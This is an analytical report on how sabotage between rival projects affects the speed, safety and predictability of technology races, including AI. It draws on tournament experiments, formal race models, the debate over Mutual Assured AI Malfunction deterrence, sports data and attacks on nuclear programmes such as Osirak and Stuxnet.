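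Charness and colleagues (2014) offered no prize and paid everyone a fixed wage for a task that took real effort, so nobody earned more by outperforming the others. One group learned nothing about relative performance, a second learned its ranking, and a third learned its ranking and could also pay to damage other people's results. People still worked in all three groups, and seeing the ranking significantly improved their performance. Final performance was significantly lower in the third group than in the second. Part of that fall was direct damage, and the rest came from people working less because they expected to be attacked. Only the reduced effort is discouragement, so a study that measured just the final output would overstate discouragement.

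This result is relevant to races in which status matters because the wage was fixed. Lazear's remedy for sabotage was to narrow the gap between winning and losing, but here people paid to harm each other even though they could not win any money. A smaller prize might therefore leave some sabotage in place.

Besides discouragement, the size of the prize can affect how projects behave. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with repeated tournaments in which both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap between the winner's and loser's wages was larger. If the prize grows as a technology nears completion, projects could become both faster and more destructive. Participants were also less destructive when the instructions openly called the behavior sabotage, so a norm is part of what restrains people, and rival states may not share it.

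Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. In *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) used a natural experiment with professional teams to test whether early winners try harder, whether they sabotage rivals to protect their lead, and whether trailing teams take more risks at the end. They found none of these effects. The study did not test whether fear of attack reduces effort in the first stage, but its results are a reason for caution in applying findings from small groups of experimental subjects to experienced competitors. Field data on sabotage are rare outside sports because saboteurs seldom leave a record.

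These experiments offer evidence about whether a threatened project slows down, but only indirect evidence about whether it becomes safer, because none of them included a disaster that would harm every competitor or a budget for safety.

### When less effort is a gain

Discouraging competitors hurts a firm or a sports league because their effort produces something of value. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the opposite is true when the effort is wasteful. If employees compete for promotion by flattering or bribing a manager, colleagues who undermine the worst offenders may benefit the firm. Political opponents do something similar when they expose a politician's lies, which also makes lying less attractive in future.

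Work on a dangerous technology falls between these cases. Faster progress brings benefits sooner, but when projects neglect the harm to others, some of their speed is wasteful in the same way as the flattery. Discouraging that wasteful speed would be a gain, provided that doing so discouraged only speed.

Fear of attack may reduce a project's whole budget instead. Investors might be reluctant to pay for data centers that an enemy could destroy, or governments might prefer to fund something less exposed. If each project in the two-project model had a budget of 0.8 instead of 1 and divided it in the same proportions, then at *e* = 1 spending on speed would fall from 0.333 to 0.267 and spending on safety from 0.667 to 0.533. Both projects would be slower, but the chance of disaster would rise from 33 to 47 percent. This is the pessimistic case, because the model doesn't account for the weaker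 technology that a smaller budget might produce. The effect also depends on which projects lose money. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the most able competitors may stay out of a contest in which they expect to be the main targets. A race could therefore lose a leader that was far enough ahead to be careful.

### Whether delay lowers the risk

Slowing a project down is enough to make it safer if knowledge about safety keeps improving in the meantime, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the paper's model, firms can move at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. A leader moving at speed *a* pulls ahead of safety at a rate of *a* − *g*, so slowing below *g* shrinks the gap. A system already ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

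The model does not include sabotage, but its assumptions can be used to work out the effect of a forced slowdown. In this example, capability and safety are measured in years of full-speed capability progress, and safety advances by three months each calendar year. Capability starts level with safety, and firms stop once they have built a system that takes four years at full speed. The hazard of disaster is 2.5 percent a year for each year of capability's lead over safety. A firm at full speed finishes in year 4 with a three-year lead, while a firm at half speed finishes in year 8 with a two-year lead. Safety catches up in year 16 in both cases, but the slower firm has a smaller lead until year 8.

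| Effect of sabotage | Risk before the system is finished | Total risk until safety catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% |
| Halves speed | 18% | 33% |
| Halves speed and safety progress | 26% | 70% |

Halving speed cuts the total risk from 45 to 33 percent but raises the risk before completion from 14 to 18 percent, because the firm spends twice as long with a system that is ahead of safety. If finishing ended the danger, for instance because the winner could then secure its technology, halving speed would do harm. A slowdown would then help only if it cut speed to less than a third of its normal level, which would bring the risk before completion below 14 percent.

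The total risk depends heavily on whether safety progress continues, as the last row shows. An attack that destroyed computers used for safety research, or made researchers stop sharing results, could slow safety as much as capability. Everything would then take twice as long at the same distance from safety, and the total risk would rise to 70 percent. Tan's game is harsher still, because waiting adds no safety.

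Sabotage might also affect whether firms choose restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, firms cannot sustain restraint when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium when it is above (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 a year. At a hazard of 0.75, the firms could either both race or both hold back.

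Now suppose sabotage limits both firms to three-quarters of full speed. A firm that moves at the pace of safety is already slower than that, so the limit affects only firms that race. The 1 in both formulas becomes 0.75, and the cutoffs drop to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.75, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even sabotage that limits every firm equally can therefore favor restraint, as long as restrained firms already move slower than the limit.

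The temptation to race can be small. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, a firm with a slight lead can race at once, or slow down until its rival catches up and then race. Against a rival that always races, racing at once is worth 0.3448 and slowing down first is worth 0.3396. An expected penalty of 2 percent for racing at once would make slowing down the better choice. The only punishment in their model is a race, which starts when one firm catches the other failing to hold back. Sabotage would be a second punishment, and it could matter most at low hazards, where the threat of a race does not deter firms.

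### Sabotage as a speed limit for AI

The best-known proposal for using sabotage in this way is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues. Wildeford and Delaney break the argument for it into four steps in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. First, a state that built superintelligence before the others could dominate them. Second, a rival that believed this would rather risk war than be dominated. Third, the leading state would rather limit its own AI development than fight that war. Fourth, both states would therefore develop AI more slowly, and neither would gain an advantage over the other.

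That argument concerns pace, but the threat also affects safety because of what would trigger it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) ties the threat above all to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of the resulting systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the gap between capability and safety would then be growing fastest. A threat aimed at that stage does not apply to slower, better-supervised work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to push a state toward less risky methods, even if that state is determined to race.

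Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat might not deter anyone, since a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. The calculation for speed limits supports this objection, because the closer the limit is to a complete halt, the closer the required damage gets to destroying the project. But the threat could still deter a project that is allowed to continue at a moderate pace, because that project has something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They hope it will delay destabilizing development for some years, until states can verify what the others are doing.

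In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see carefully designed deterrence, alongside cooperation, as a possible alternative to racing. If both sides slowed down, each side's chance of winning would stay about the same, so both could gain from the slowdown, as in the two-project model.

Most critics focus on where to set the limit that would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, objects that fully automated AI research is about the last point at which anyone could react. Ordinary use of AI in software development could turn into recursive self-improvement with little warning. A state could also approach the limit in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Setting the limit earlier is difficult too, because a model built for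 programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. In Hendrycks and Khoja's scheme, states would start with mild interference and escalate if a rival continued.

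Such a ladder works more like damage that grows with speed than like a fixed limit. It is less vulnerable to salami slicing because each step toward the danger brings a little more harm, but it also means that some sabotage is always going on. A vague trigger has another drawback for safety. States can simply avoid the act in the power-grid example, but every leading laboratory has to keep working on AI. If a laboratory cannot tell which work will provoke an attack, it cannot protect itself by doing that work more carefully, and the threat starts to resemble a blind one.

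MIRI would prefer limits on things rivals can see much earlier, such as advanced chip production or how much computing power a state concentrates in data centers. These limits would be easier to monitor but would delay other benefits of AI. By the reasoning above, they would also need a heavier threat to enforce them, because each side would have to give up more.

To enforce a limit on conduct, rivals must also be able to observe that conduct. Wildeford and Delaney point out that states might spread training across many sites or hide it underground, and that a rival might misjudge a system's abilities even if the rival knew where the system was. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections and methods for verifying the location of chips, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept them. MIRI calls the original version of this argument circular, because a state needs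 to see a violation before it can threaten to punish one, yet the threat is supposed to produce that visibility. The way around this would be to threaten other targets, such as industries unrelated to AI, which would make the dispute far more dangerous.

In one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. With the same values as before, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.75 a year, firms can sustain restraint only if that time is no more than about three months. The limit is one month at a hazard of 0.6 and about seven months at 0.9. These figures depend on arbitrary choices of scale, but the pattern is that the less dangerous firms believe the technology to be, the sooner they must learn of a violation.

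**Hardening.** A state that doesn't want to slow down could defend its projects against sabotage instead. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of protecting AI projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would be cheap. Large data centers give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and protecting everything else would take resources away from research and development. That should slow the state down, though some of the money could come from its safety budget, as in the model with hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather have states agree not to harden their projects much. Such an agreement would keep the threat of sabotage credible and spare both sides the expense, but it would also leave the projects open to theft and to attackers outside the agreement.

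### Whether destroying data centers stops progress

Even a successful strike might only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move a training run to another site. According to MIRI, developers who discover tampering can go back to the last good copy of the model. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has more operators, so an attack on it might affect an even smaller share.

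Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI development is highly concentrated. The leading projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Both accounts can be right, since a state may be able to stop a rival for a year but not permanently.

A state that believes superintelligence would bring permanent dominance won't give up the attempt to avoid a few months' delay, so the threat of delay alone won't deter it. Delay could still be enough to improve safety if safety work continued in the meantime. In the example with three months of safety progress a year, a strike that halted all development for a year would close only three months of the gap, and the systems already built would remain as dangerous as safety research had left them. Deleting the most advanced models would narrow the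 gap at once, but their builders would still know how to make them again.

MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing at a reduced pace, and the situation was stable. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, and players in a game may attack more freely than governments would. Still, this outcome differs from the one MAIM is meant to produce. Rivals who attack continually do not reward restraint, so their sabotage slows the race without giving anyone a reason to be more careful. Whether the sabotage improves safety then depends on what it destroys and how much safety work survives.

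### Whether rivals would spare a slow project

The threat of sabotage can make a project slow down only if its rivals would then leave it alone. Root's one-round game between the United States and China gives reason to doubt that they would. In the game, each side does better by sabotaging its rival even when the rival cooperates, so neither can avoid attack by showing restraint.

Adding either repeated play or "wonder weapons" (decisive new arms that an AGI breakthrough might make possible) makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable, as preemptive strikes do. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma. A player that expects to meet the same opponent again may cooperate for fear of retaliation. That fear weakens if one side might win so decisively that there is no next round, which could explain why repetition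 doesn't help here.

Root's final version accounts for safety through accumulating risks, which include misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. An example with payoffs invented for this report shows how such risks could make cooperation possible. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. A lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Suppose each side's sabotage also adds a chance *p* of a catastrophe that reduces both payoffs to zero, so that the chance is 2*p* if both sabotage. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 from cooperating once *p* is above 25 percent. Against a rival that sabotages, cooperating is better only when *p* is above about 33 percent.

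Both sides therefore sabotage below 25 percent and cooperate above 33 percent. Between those levels, they might both cooperate or both sabotage, depending on what each expects the other to do. Rivals who distrust each other can then stay stuck with the worse outcome, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

The example assumes that sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely, as it would if threatened projects cut their testing. If sabotage instead made both sides slower and safer, the shared risk of catastrophe would give each side another reason to attack. The two sides would keep sabotaging each other however dangerous the technology became, and each government could claim, with some justification, that its attacks made the world safer.

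## Whether sabotage makes the winner less predictable

Continual sabotage also affects who wins the race. An attack on the leading project improves its rivals' chances, and an attack that could hit any project makes the result depend more on luck. Both kinds of attack can make the winner harder to predict, but in the two-project model they tend to have opposite effects on safety.

### How sabotage changes the odds

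Suppose the leader wins with probability *p* and the laggard with probability 1 − *p*. If a win for the leader counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

*p*(1 − *p*).

The variance is zero when the winner is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the race is even. For a leader whose probability of winning is *p* = 0.8, it is 0.16.

Sabotaging the leader makes the winner harder to predict if it makes the race closer. If attacks cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, the variance of the outcome rises from 0.16 to 0.24. But if they cut it to 0.1, the variance falls to 0.09, because the former laggard is now the clear favorite. Sabotaging the laggard lowers the variance, also to 0.09 if the leader's chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In an even race the variance is already at its maximum, so an attack on one side makes the winner easier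 to predict.

Attacks that fall on both projects alike can have the same effect, because the leader starts with a better chance of winning and so has more to lose. Suppose each project independently has a 30 percent chance of being ended by an attack. Both survive 49 percent of the time, and the leader then wins four times out of five. The leader is the only survivor 21 percent of the time, and the same is true of the laggard. The leader therefore wins 60.2 percent of the time, the laggard wins 30.8 percent and nobody wins the other 9 percent. When someone does win, the variance is 0.22.

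### Who gets sabotaged

Theory predicts that in contests with at least three players, the most able player will suffer the most sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite models by Chen (2003) and Münster (2007), among others, for this result. A saboteur who expects one rival to beat everyone else gains nothing by damaging the others, because the strong rival would still win. The weaker players therefore all target the strongest. Shubik noticed a similar problem in 1954 in three-person shooting contests, where the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two shoot at that person first.

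Targeting the leader tends to make a race more even. Once attacks have pulled the leader down to the level of the next-best competitor, the two are equally good targets.

With only two players, neither can choose whom to attack, but the weaker one may still attack more. *Dirty Air, Dirty Play* (Grund and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Chen's model implies that a wider gap in ability gives weaker players more reason to sabotage stronger ones. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues in which the weaker player relies more on sabotage if honest effort brings that player less and sabotage can replace effort.

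Judo referees penalize obstructive acts such as bending back an opponent's finger or refusing to fight. In *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) treated these penalties as sabotage and counted them in 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 World Championships. Fighters received more penalties against higher-ranked opponents (a correlation of 0.15) and slightly fewer when they ranked higher themselves (−0.04). In a regression with both rankings on the same scale, the coefficient was 0.487 for the opponent's ranking and −0.181 for the fighter's own.

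A correlation of 0.15 is weak. Some of the penalties are also for excessive defense, and many people would fight defensively against a stronger opponent even if they had no wish to break the rules.

A rule change gives clearer evidence about how the punishment for sabotage affects its use. Before 2009, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent a small score, but from 2009 it was only a warning. The average number of penalties per fighter per fight rose from 0.46 to 0.99, and the share of fights decided by penalties rose from 10.6 to 17.3 percent. Strong and weak fighters responded about equally. Balafoutas and colleagues did not test whether favorites lost more often under the new rule, so their study shows who attacks whom but not whether the attacks made winners less predictable.

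In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues studied 765 matches in Germany's top football league from 2005 to 2008, using betting odds to identify the favorites. Underdogs relied more on fouls, and favorites more on successful tackles. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019) also finds that lower-ability teams are more likely to commit sabotage.

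Grund and Hirsch used air pollution as a nearly random disturbance. They matched 71,710 records of individual players in German league matches between 2009 and 2024 with the level of fine dust near the stadium at kickoff. An extra 10 micrograms of dust per cubic meter was associated with 0.6 percent more fouls, or about one more foul every six matches. Players on weaker teams accounted for most of the increase. Grund and Hirsch think dirty air impairs weaker players more, which widens the gap in ability and makes fouling more attractive. But players who are short of breath may also foul by accident, and it isn't possible to tell from a foul alone whether it was deliberate.

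Stronger competitors sabotage too. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* finds that favorites who are losing badly increase their fouling more than losing underdogs do. When a leader sabotages to protect its lead, the result becomes more predictable. After Spain's football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey.

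Making a contest more even can increase sabotage. In British handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight. The survey reports that this makes the top horse less likely to win, as intended, but also makes jockeys more likely to bump or block one another. In European football, yellow cards are most common when one goal separates the teams. If rival projects behave similarly, attacks that narrow a lead could provoke further attacks.

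The survey's most direct evidence that apparent success attracts sabotage is an experiment on bowerbirds. Male bowerbirds build decorated structures to attract females and wreck those of their rivals. When researchers added an unusually large number of berries to some structures, other males destroyed more of those structures.

### Why a closer race is less safe

To see what levelling does to safety, suppose that one project in the two-project model gets more speed than the other from each unit it spends. With *e* = 1, a project's payoff is its chance of winning, *p*, times its safety, *s*. Extra spending on speed raises its chance of winning at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*. The variance appears in this expression because speed matters most when the result is open. The loss of safety costs the project *p*, so in equilibrium

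*p*(1 − *p*)*s* / *x* = *p*.

Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives

*s* = 1 / (2 − *p*).

A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning chooses a safety of 0.833, and the laggard, with a 20 percent chance, chooses 0.556. Because the leader usually wins, the winner's expected safety is 0.778. In an even race, both choose 0.667. Making the race even therefore raises the chance of disaster from 22 to 33 percent.

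The laggard becomes more careful when the race is level, because it has a better chance of benefiting from its own safety work. But the leader's loss of caution outweighs this, so caution falls overall, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fernández Domingos and Han offer only weak evidence that people who are ahead play more safely.

A leader can invest this little in speed and still win 80 percent of the time only if it gets nearly 11 times as much speed as the laggard from each unit it invests.

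### Why random knockouts can make projects more careful

Now suppose that two equal projects each face a knockout with probability *q*, independently of each other. A project that survives wins automatically if its rival does not. If both survive, the usual contest decides. A surviving project's chance of winning is therefore

*q* + (1 − *q*)*P*,

where *P* is its share of total speed. In an even race this comes to (1 + *q*)/2, and extra spending on speed raises it at a rate of only (1 − *q*)/(4*x*). At *e* = 1, the gain from speed equals the loss of safety when

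(1 − *q*)*s* / (4*x*) = (1 + *q*)/2,

which gives

*s* = 2(1 + *q*) / (3 + *q*).

With *q* = 0.3, safety rises from 0.667 to 0.788, so the chance of disaster if someone wins falls from 33 percent to 21 percent. Safety rises because some wins now come from luck, and a project that wins by luck would rather have a safe technology than a fast one.

Among races that someone wins, the variance stays at 0.25 throughout, so the winner is no harder to predict than before. Safety improves because speed now decides fewer races. For any level of enmity, random knockouts have the same effect on safety as multiplying *e* by (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), which is 0.54 when *q* is 0.3.

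This effect requires that one project can survive when the other does not. If a single blockade of chip supplies would stop both, *q* cancels out and safety stays at 0.667. If both projects could wait to see the outcome of the attacks before dividing their budgets, a sole survivor would have nobody to race and could choose total safety, which would raise the winner's expected safety to 0.82.

### The two effects together

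Sabotage that is sure to cut a project's speed by 30 percent and sabotage that has a 30 percent chance of stopping it completely cause the same average loss of speed. In the uneven race, however, they have very different effects on safety.

| Attack (*e* = 1) | Leader's share of wins | Variance | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster if someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 22% |
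| Leader loses 30% of its speed | 77% | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 25% |
| Laggard loses 30% of its speed | 83% | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 20% |
| Leader has a 30% risk of a knockout | 61% | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 13% |
| Laggard has a 30% risk of a knockout | 83% | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Each has a 30% risk of a knockout | 69% | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 12% |

Sabotage that is certain to set the leader back narrows the gap and makes the race more dangerous. A random chance of knocking the leader out makes the winner even less predictable, but it lowers the chance of disaster from 22 to 13 percent. Most of this drop comes from the laggard taking more care, because it now has a good chance of winning without having to outrun anyone. The leader also becomes more careful because the laggard has slowed down. The leader's own risk of being knocked out does not directly change its choice, because that risk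 reduces its payoff by the same fraction whatever it does.

Two races can become equally unpredictable even if one is more dangerous than the other. A guaranteed loss of speed could also lower the leader's share of wins to 61 percent, but only if it removed about 80 percent of the leader's speed. The chance of disaster would then be 32 percent.

The improvement depends on the projects changing their plans in response to the threat. If both faced a 30 percent risk of sabotage but kept their original plans, the chance of disaster would rise from 22 to 26 percent, because the reckless laggard would win more often. This would happen if the projects did not know about the threat or did not believe in it.

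Waiting for a rival's bad luck is also safer in the model than in reality. If only one project survives, it wins however slow it is, because the model has no third project to overtake it and no penalty for finishing late.

### When speed affects the risk of a knockout

The gain in safety also requires that *q* not depend on a project's speed or how long it takes to finish. Otherwise a project can change its chance of survival by going faster or slower, and that effect can easily outweigh the effect of luck.

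In the even race with a 30 percent knockout risk, the whole gain in safety would disappear if going 10 percent faster raised a project's chance of survival from 70 to just 71.6 percent. If the threat of attack were constant until a project finished, and the time to finish were inversely proportional to speed, going 10 percent faster would raise the chance of survival to 72.3 percent. Each project would then choose a safety of 0.615, less than if there were no sabotage. The same pressure to finish sooner shortens testing in the exposure model.

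If faster projects were more likely to be sabotaged, they would have a reason to slow down, as they do when saboteurs attack whoever takes an early lead. Safety would rise further, but because of how saboteurs chose their targets rather than because of luck.

### Decisiveness and information

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines closeness and luck in one model. It keeps the capabilities and payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' model but doesn't assume that the best performer always wins. A state's chance of winning is a logistic function of how far its performance exceeds its rival's. The steepness of the curve, *m*, measures decisiveness, and at *m* = 0 each state has an even chance of winning.

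Their results mostly agree with the two-project model. If the states do not know each other's capabilities, greater decisiveness increases the risk unless the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises sharply with *m* and then falls slightly once *m* is above 20. As *m* grows without limit, the states' choices approach those in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a wider gap makes the leader safer.

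The model does not include sabotage, but adding random knockouts is simple when the states are equally capable and know it. Without attacks, each chooses

*s* = 2 / (*me*),

with a ceiling of 1. At *e* = 0.9 and *m* = 10, safety is 0.22. A 30 percent knockout risk has the same effect as dividing *m* by 1.86, which raises safety to 0.41. The chance effect therefore does not depend on the ratio rule for picking the winner.

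Whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer also depends on decisiveness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities drawn from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. A visible attack, such as a fire at a data center, shows everyone that the gap has changed. By this reasoning, it would do the most harm if it revealed a close race in which small leads were decisive.

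Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race in which states do not know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. Hidden tampering could create this uncertainty by leaving a project unsure how well its machines worked. But the project would also have reason to doubt its safety tests, a possibility not included in the model.

The paper's historical example of decisiveness is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more on speed. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which increased enmity, so the change in spending can't be attributed to decisiveness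 alone.

### Frustrated laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states' knowledge of a technology advances randomly through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most capable version it can build is also the least safe, but a state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk. In one example, a state below that level has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the most capable version it can build, and a 1 percent chance each time it deploys the version one level down.

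A laggard at the first level has no safer version to choose. If it is hostile enough to the leader and its basic technology has a good enough chance of success, it deploys anyway. The leader may then take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up to the second level, it can deploy an equally capable version at a risk of 1 percent instead of 11 percent, so the race is then safer when the two are tied than when one is ahead.

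A tie is instead more dangerous if enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is poor, because the laggard then waits while it is behind and deploys only after it has caught up. If enmity is low enough, both states wait for the third level, and there is no risk whether or not they are tied. Under the conditions for which Stafford and colleagues prove this result, a tie is safer only if the product of enmity and the chance that the basic technology takes effect is above a threshold.

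Their result does not show that sabotaging a leader would make a race safer. The laggard in the model becomes safer because it learns more, but sabotage can make a race closer without adding to either state's knowledge. If an attack set the leader's knowledge back to the first level, neither state would have a safer version. If it destroyed only equipment, the leader would keep its knowledge and could still be careful, but the laggard would know no more than before.

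Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders facing a reckless laggard could help it catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Sabotaging the laggard might also make it give up, by reducing what its technology could achieve. But an attack that only made it angrier would make it less likely to give up, and in their model greater enmity never reduces the risk. They caution that reducing enmity may be better than trying to change the gap between the two.

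Sabotage could also make a technology more dangerous to deploy, which sometimes improves safety in the model. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard stops deploying once the risk of using its best version rises above about 17 percent, and the leader also waits above about 20 percent. A state that suspected tampering might therefore hold back, but unsuspected tampering would only make a disaster more likely.

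### Which effect to expect

How close the race is should matter more when attacks cause losses that projects can foresee and survive. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and both sides expect sabotage to delay the leader by ten months. The leader must then plan for a close race, and it cannot win by default because its rival is unharmed.

Chance should matter more when attacks are rare, devastating and unrelated to what a project does. Attacks by terrorists who don't care who wins, or damage from an unrelated war, might come close to this. The risk would also have to be substantial. If attacks had already levelled a race from 0.8 to 0.5, each project would need a 27 percent risk of a random knockout to bring the winner's expected safety back to 0.778.

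Deliberate sabotage by rivals rarely meets those conditions. Evidence from sports suggests that saboteurs respond to an opponent's strength and the score, so a project's risk of being sabotaged would depend partly on how fast it moved. Large state projects can also often rebuild after an attack. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay the leader than to end projects regardless of their speed. Such delays make a race more dangerous unless the leader can avoid them by slowing down.

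The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. After an early setback, both projects have time to adjust their safety to their new odds of winning, so even a random attack can make the race closer and less careful. A strike just before completion leaves no time to recover, so its effect is closer to knocking the project out of the race. But a project that expects a late strike can try to finish before it comes, and its risk of being hit then depends on its speed.

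## How sabotaged nuclear programmes responded

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest historical parallel to dangerous projects under attack. Saboteurs and bombers have hit several of them, and outsiders have sometimes learned how the programmes responded. Outsiders can often see signs of a change of pace or better protection, such as rebuilt factories and new tunnels. Safety work is harder to see, because states rarely publish what they spend on preventing accidents. The nearest substitute for that information is the record of outside oversight, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors check whether a state is diverting material to weapons. They don't certify that plants are safe, so their loss of access is only indirect evidence about safety.

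### Osirak and Norwegian heavy water

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Thirty years later, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* assessed the result using several new Iraqi sources. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the strike, and the strike led it to start a secret one. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route, but a decade later it was on the threshold of a weapons capability despite "gross inefficiencies".

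How long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts the delay was substantial, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. A commentary that draws on Reiter's work, excerpted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), argues that even if Iraq had evaded detection, it might not have made enough plutonium for one bomb until well into the 1990s. The secret programme came close to a bomb by about 1991, so the attack may have brought an Iraqi bomb nearer.

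That conclusion assumes that Iraq would not have started a weapons programme anyway. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. If it would have started a programme regardless, the strike closed one of its two routes to a bomb and probably delayed the programme. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike created the project. The race models leave this possibility out because they take the number of projects as given and cover only how each divides its budget.

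Iraq protected the new programme by hiding it. French technicians worked at Osirak, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The secret programme had neither, and its extent surprised the UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The debate over Osirak is about how close Iraq came to a bomb, and it offers no direct evidence on how carefully Iraqi engineers worked. This is a guess, but a programme that wasted as much effort as Braut-Hegghammer describes may also have been careless about accidents.

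In an opinion piece on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asks what an attacker should do with the time an attack gains. The options are more strikes, containment or regime change. In Iraq, the first two largely failed and the third was disastrous. Delay could be more useful in a race for AI because safety research might catch up in the meantime, whereas delaying a bomb doesn't make it less dangerous to its builder's enemies.

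Iraq could switch to another route, but Germany in the Second World War had no good substitute for Norwegian heavy water. German scientists needed heavy water for the kind of reactor they were trying to build, and a plant at Vemork in Norway was their main source. Norwegian commandos blew up its production equipment in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months. American bombers hit it that November. When Germany tried to ship the remaining stock home in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

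Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The delay lasted because the Allies kept attacking the same bottleneck. The delay may have mattered little to the outcome of the war, since Germany had already decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb. We also can't tell from the attacks whether German scientists became more or less careful.

### The dispute over Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm worked in secret, so Iran could not respond to it as an attack at first. The worm targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactor fuel or bombs. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the old ones had broken. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not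 usually in such numbers, and the worm may have been the cause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, later admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

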